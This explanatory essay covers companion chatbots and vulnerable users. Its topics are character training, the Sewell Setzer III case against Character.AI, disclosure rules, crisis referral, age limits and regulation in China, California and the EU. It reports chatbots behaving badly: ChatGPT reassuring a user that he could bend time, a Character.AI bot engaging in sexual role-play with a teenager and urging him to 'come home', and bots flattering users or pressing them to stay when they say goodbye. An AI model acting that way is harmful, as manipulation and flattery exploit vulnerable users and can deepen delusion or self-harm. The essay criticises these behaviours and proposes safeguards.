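In Roland Berger's *AI and you*, which credits Replika with more than two million users a month, Kuyda says that simulated conversations should add to human company, not replace it. She thinks which of the two happens has a lot to do with "how you design the product or the business", and that "it could go in both directions".

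## Vulnerable users and responsible conversation design

In his UX Magazine articles, Gravestein says people who understand people should decide how a chatbot talks, and nobody should pass it off as human. He doesn't single out any group as most at risk, because he treats hearing a personality in a chatbot as universal. More specific requirements, such as crisis referrals and age limits, come from others.

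### Who is most at risk

Tech Policy Press' *AI chatbots are emotionally deceptive by design* says that neurodiverse people, and teenagers with little experience of relationships, may be more vulnerable to emotional manipulation. *Emotional Reliance on AI*, from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, adds that socially vulnerable users appear to be at greater risk, as they were with earlier technologies. When the centre asked participants in a discussion whether emotional reliance on AI was fundamentally new, slightly more said no than yes.

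The people who seek legal help are a rather different group. Meetali Jain, founder of Tech Justice Law, estimates that about 250 people have contacted the organisation since May 2024 about harm they blame on chatbots, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘Social media on steroids’* (2026). Roughly 80 per cent were men. People in the group typically started by using a chatbot for something like dinner plans, and at its peak their use could reach 10 to 16 hours a day. One client, a 31-year-old cybersecurity professional, came to believe he had discovered how to bend time after ChatGPT repeatedly assured him he had.

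People who contact a lawyer aren't a representative sample, so these figures are weak evidence about users in general. They do suggest that a designer who thinks only of lonely teenagers on companion apps will overlook some people in serious trouble.

### Gravestein on character training

A company could try to protect every user at once by training a better character into its model. Gravestein rejects at least one version of this idea in the title of his 26 June 2025 essay, *Character Training As An Alignment Technique Is Deeply Flawed*, though the subtitle gives no reasons. Alignment means getting an AI system to act on the values its makers intend, so he is objecting to character training as a way to make a model behave well. This is narrower than objecting to chatbots with personalities. He argued in 2023 that a chatbot will have a personality anyway.

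Gravestein took up a related subject on 26 January 2026 in *A Letter To Amanda Askell*, "About Claude's new constitution." *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), published five days earlier, sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its model and says that the document plays a crucial role in training. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (2026) notes that the constitution expresses the wish for Claude to be a good person and apologises for calling Claude "it". The blogger finds the document fascinating but is less keen on anthropomorphising models.

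The available evidence is more favourable to character training than Gravestein's title suggests. Researchers at Anthropic found that training Claude on stories about AIs behaving admirably improved its behaviour even on tests that looked nothing like the stories. Richer descriptions of Claude's character were also among their best methods, while examples of good behaviour alone were often not enough. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this result, but *Character training side effects* also reports that most character-trained models took on the intended values, though with some unintended effects.

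The technique seems to work, at least in part, but for companion apps the bigger worry is which character a company chooses to train. Lambert says in a lecture that AI labs make small changes to a model's personality over time to improve the user's experience. He also recalls that Anthropic first aimed for an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless, but a year later published a paper in which it trained a model on human preferences for only helpfulness and harmlessness. A companion could be helpful and harmless by most people's standards and still regularly flatter its user.

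### The death of Sewell Setzer III

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to a Character.AI chatbot that played Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself* (Barron, 2025) calls it the first suit in a US federal court to accuse an AI company of causing a user's death.

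Garcia alleged that Character.AI was a defective product. She said its humanlike chatbots drew her son into highly sexualised and depressive exchanges that led to addictive and life-threatening behaviour. The company replied that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words as speech, as it does songs and video games. If a court had accepted that defence, Garcia could have lost the negligence claim even if the company had designed the product badly.

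The judge set a trial for November 2026, but the parties settled first. A Character.AI spokesperson told the Bureau that the company and the families suing it over alleged injuries to minors had reached "a comprehensive settlement of all claims". The settlement leaves Garcia's central allegation without a verdict, and it doesn't establish that the company was at fault.

The chat logs show that the chatbots engaged in sexual role-play with a child, which is a serious failure whatever it led to. But the logs can't show what would have happened to Setzer without the app, since he may have turned to it because he was already unhappy.

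Even a proven link in this case wouldn't show how common such harm is. To find that out, researchers would have to compare the rate of harm among users with the rate among similar teenagers who don't use the apps. jasmi.news' *AI friends too cheap to meter* cites a 2025 Common Sense Media survey in which 52 per cent of American teenagers were regular users of AI companions. Among so many people, some would die by suicide even if the apps had no effect, and a small increase in risk could cause many deaths without being visible in any single case.

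### Saying plainly that it is a machine

Before the current companion boom, the software company SAP's guidance on conversational products, *CUX Ethics* (2020), already required business chatbots to identify themselves as bots and never pretend to be "a human or a known person". Disclosure protects people who might otherwise think they are talking to a person, with very little inconvenience to everyone else.

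A disclaimer does little about attachment because, as Monti explains, people apply social habits to machines even when they know they are machines. Character.AI's screen showed a reminder in small type that everything the characters said was made up. While a reply was on its way, the same screen showed three dots in a bubble, as a phone does when a friend is typing. Setzer wrote about Daenerys in his journal as though she were real.

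The second half of SAP's rule matters too. After Setzer's death, his mother discovered chatbots imitating him on Character.AI. Jain spoke to one and found the voice "eerily similar". A label would not have helped Setzer's family, who objected to the imitation itself.

### Not claiming feelings

A chatbot that says it is hurt or lonely can make its user feel responsible for it. Tech Policy Press wants chatbots to stop pretending to be human, and some critics would even stop them from using the word "I". In a New York Times report quoted by FlowingData, Kashmir Hill describes a critic who objected when ChatGPT apologised for being unable to help. He suggested it say instead that OpenAI had designed the model not to respond to such requests, which makes it clear who made the decision. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, agrees with him.

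There is a good case for banning chatbots from pretending to suffer, because pleading with users who try to leave does keep them talking. There is less reason to ban chatbots from saying "I", since flattery distorts people's judgement even when it comes in a machine-like style, and an impersonal chatbot might not make lonely users feel heard.

Designers can keep most of that benefit without making the chatbot pretend to have feelings. It can respond to a user's day with "That sounds exhausting." If it says "I was miserable while you were at work," it makes the user feel they have to look after it too.

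### Letting users leave

When somebody says goodnight, the chatbot should say goodnight back. This measure addresses the replies pressing users to stay that De Freitas and colleagues found when they analysed 1,200 real farewells, and their experiments give it better support than any other measure has. Users lose almost nothing, because they have already decided to go. Anyone who enjoys a character that begs them to stay could turn that behaviour on.

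The company may not lose much either, because companion apps already lose many customers over time, as De Freitas and colleagues note.

A decent ending also matters when a company shuts its app down, as happened with Soulmate. Giving users advance notice and a copy of their conversations would cost the company little, though it wouldn't remove their grief.

### Limiting use

Time limits are meant to stop a habit from crowding out sleep, work and other people. Barron describes Character.AI users on Reddit who reported using it for eight hours at a time and missing final exams. An investor in the company boasted that its users spent an average of two hours a day on the platform.

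The evidence for a fixed limit on usage time is weak, since neither the four-week ChatGPT trial nor the survey of companion users showed that long hours make people lonelier. A strict cap would also restrict people who have chronic illnesses or nobody else to talk to, and who may have good reasons for using the app a lot.

Platformer proposes that companies look for early signs of an unhealthy relationship, perhaps with automated classifiers like those OpenAI used in its research. A sharp rise in use, or chats that now run through the night, would be more informative than total daily use. This would intrude on users' privacy, because the software has to monitor intimate conversations. Users can also get around a limit by switching to another service. Sara Megan Kay, who met her AI husband on Replika, now uses other AI tools to talk to him as well, Axios reports.

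### Referring people in crisis to human help

Early in 2025 the Dutch Data Protection Authority reported on nine of the most popular chatbots that app stores offered as virtual friends, therapists or life coaches. According to IO+'s *AI chatbots jeopardize human connection* (2025), the chatbots missed nuances and regularly gave inappropriate and harmful replies to users with mental health problems. In a crisis, they rarely or never referred users to professional help. The authority attributed the poor replies partly to the use of language models trained mainly on English text.

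The authority didn't name the apps, so customers couldn't avoid the worst ones. The apps may have improved since, and the test can't show how many real users were harmed. Still, failing to mention a helpline is a basic omission that is easy to fix. SAP already advised designers in 2020 to direct people to a human when a conversation fails.

Recognising the crisis is harder. Former Google employees told Barron they could easily get Meena, an earlier chatbot they had worked on, to respond properly to an explicit statement about suicide. But people in despair often speak indirectly. Setzer wrote to Daenerys about "coming home", and the character urged him to come.

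A referral may also fail when a chatbot does give one. Months before his death, Setzer told a different Character.AI bot, which played a therapist, that he was thinking of suicide. It urged him not to act and suggested he contact family, friends or a suicide hotline. He answered, "You really don't understand." His disclosure apparently did not change how the Daenerys bot talked to him, which suggests that a company should respond to a crisis across the user's whole account, whichever character the user tells.

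Some users want to talk about dark feelings without setting off an alarm. If a chatbot responds to every sad remark by referring them to a phone number, some will stop mentioning how they feel. A false alarm is worse when it leads to contact with someone else, particularly if that person is part of the problem.

### Excluding minors

Jain argues that children are particularly vulnerable because their brains are still developing. A ban would keep them away from sexual role-play and from a partner who never disagrees, at an age when they are learning how relationships work. No experiment has shown that a ban improves teenagers' mental health, so the argument rests mainly on caution and on failures like those in Setzer's chats. That seems enough to justify keeping children out of romantic and sexual products, but less clearly enough to justify keeping a 17-year-old from every supportive chatbot.

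Excluding children from companion chatbots would deprive some teenagers of a private place to talk about things they can't raise at home. It would also affect adults, because companies would have to check everyone's age. Parents can't be expected to protect children on their own. Setzer's parents had his passcode and limited his screen time, but his mother had never heard of Character.AI until a detective told her about it.

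### What companies and governments now require

In November 2025, after a short period with a daily time limit, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters and introduced age checks. Younger users could still make stories and videos. The phased withdrawal was more considerate than Luka's sudden change to Replika, but teenagers attached to a character still lost those conversations within weeks.

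Dupré (2026), in *China Is Cracking Down on AI Companions*, reports that China introduced rules in July 2026 to curb "emotional dependence" on chatbots, especially those with humanlike personas. The rules ban minors from having relationships with AI and require companies to alert a user's emergency contact when the user seems to be in a mental health crisis. OpenAI offers a similar feature but lets users choose whether to turn it on, which matters to someone whose emergency contact is a controlling husband.

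The Chinese government also worries about falling birth rates and wants people to find human partners. This is a different aim from protecting users. A woman who is content with her AI boyfriend is a problem for the government but not for a conversation designer.

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and relies more on disclosure. Operators must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a protocol for suicidal users that includes referring them to crisis services. Users known to be minors get a reminder at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. The law doesn't ban minors from companion apps, so teenagers keep whatever benefit they get, but a reminder every three hours is a mild measure for a teenager who chats for eight hours.

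The European Union's AI Act requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI unless this is obvious. It also prohibits systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation in ways that distort their behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. This could cover the worst treatment of vulnerable users, but would be hard to apply to small, everyday flattery or guilt-tripping. Neither the EU Act nor California's law specifically requires a chatbot to let users say goodbye without pressing them to stay, although this would burden users less than any of the other measures.
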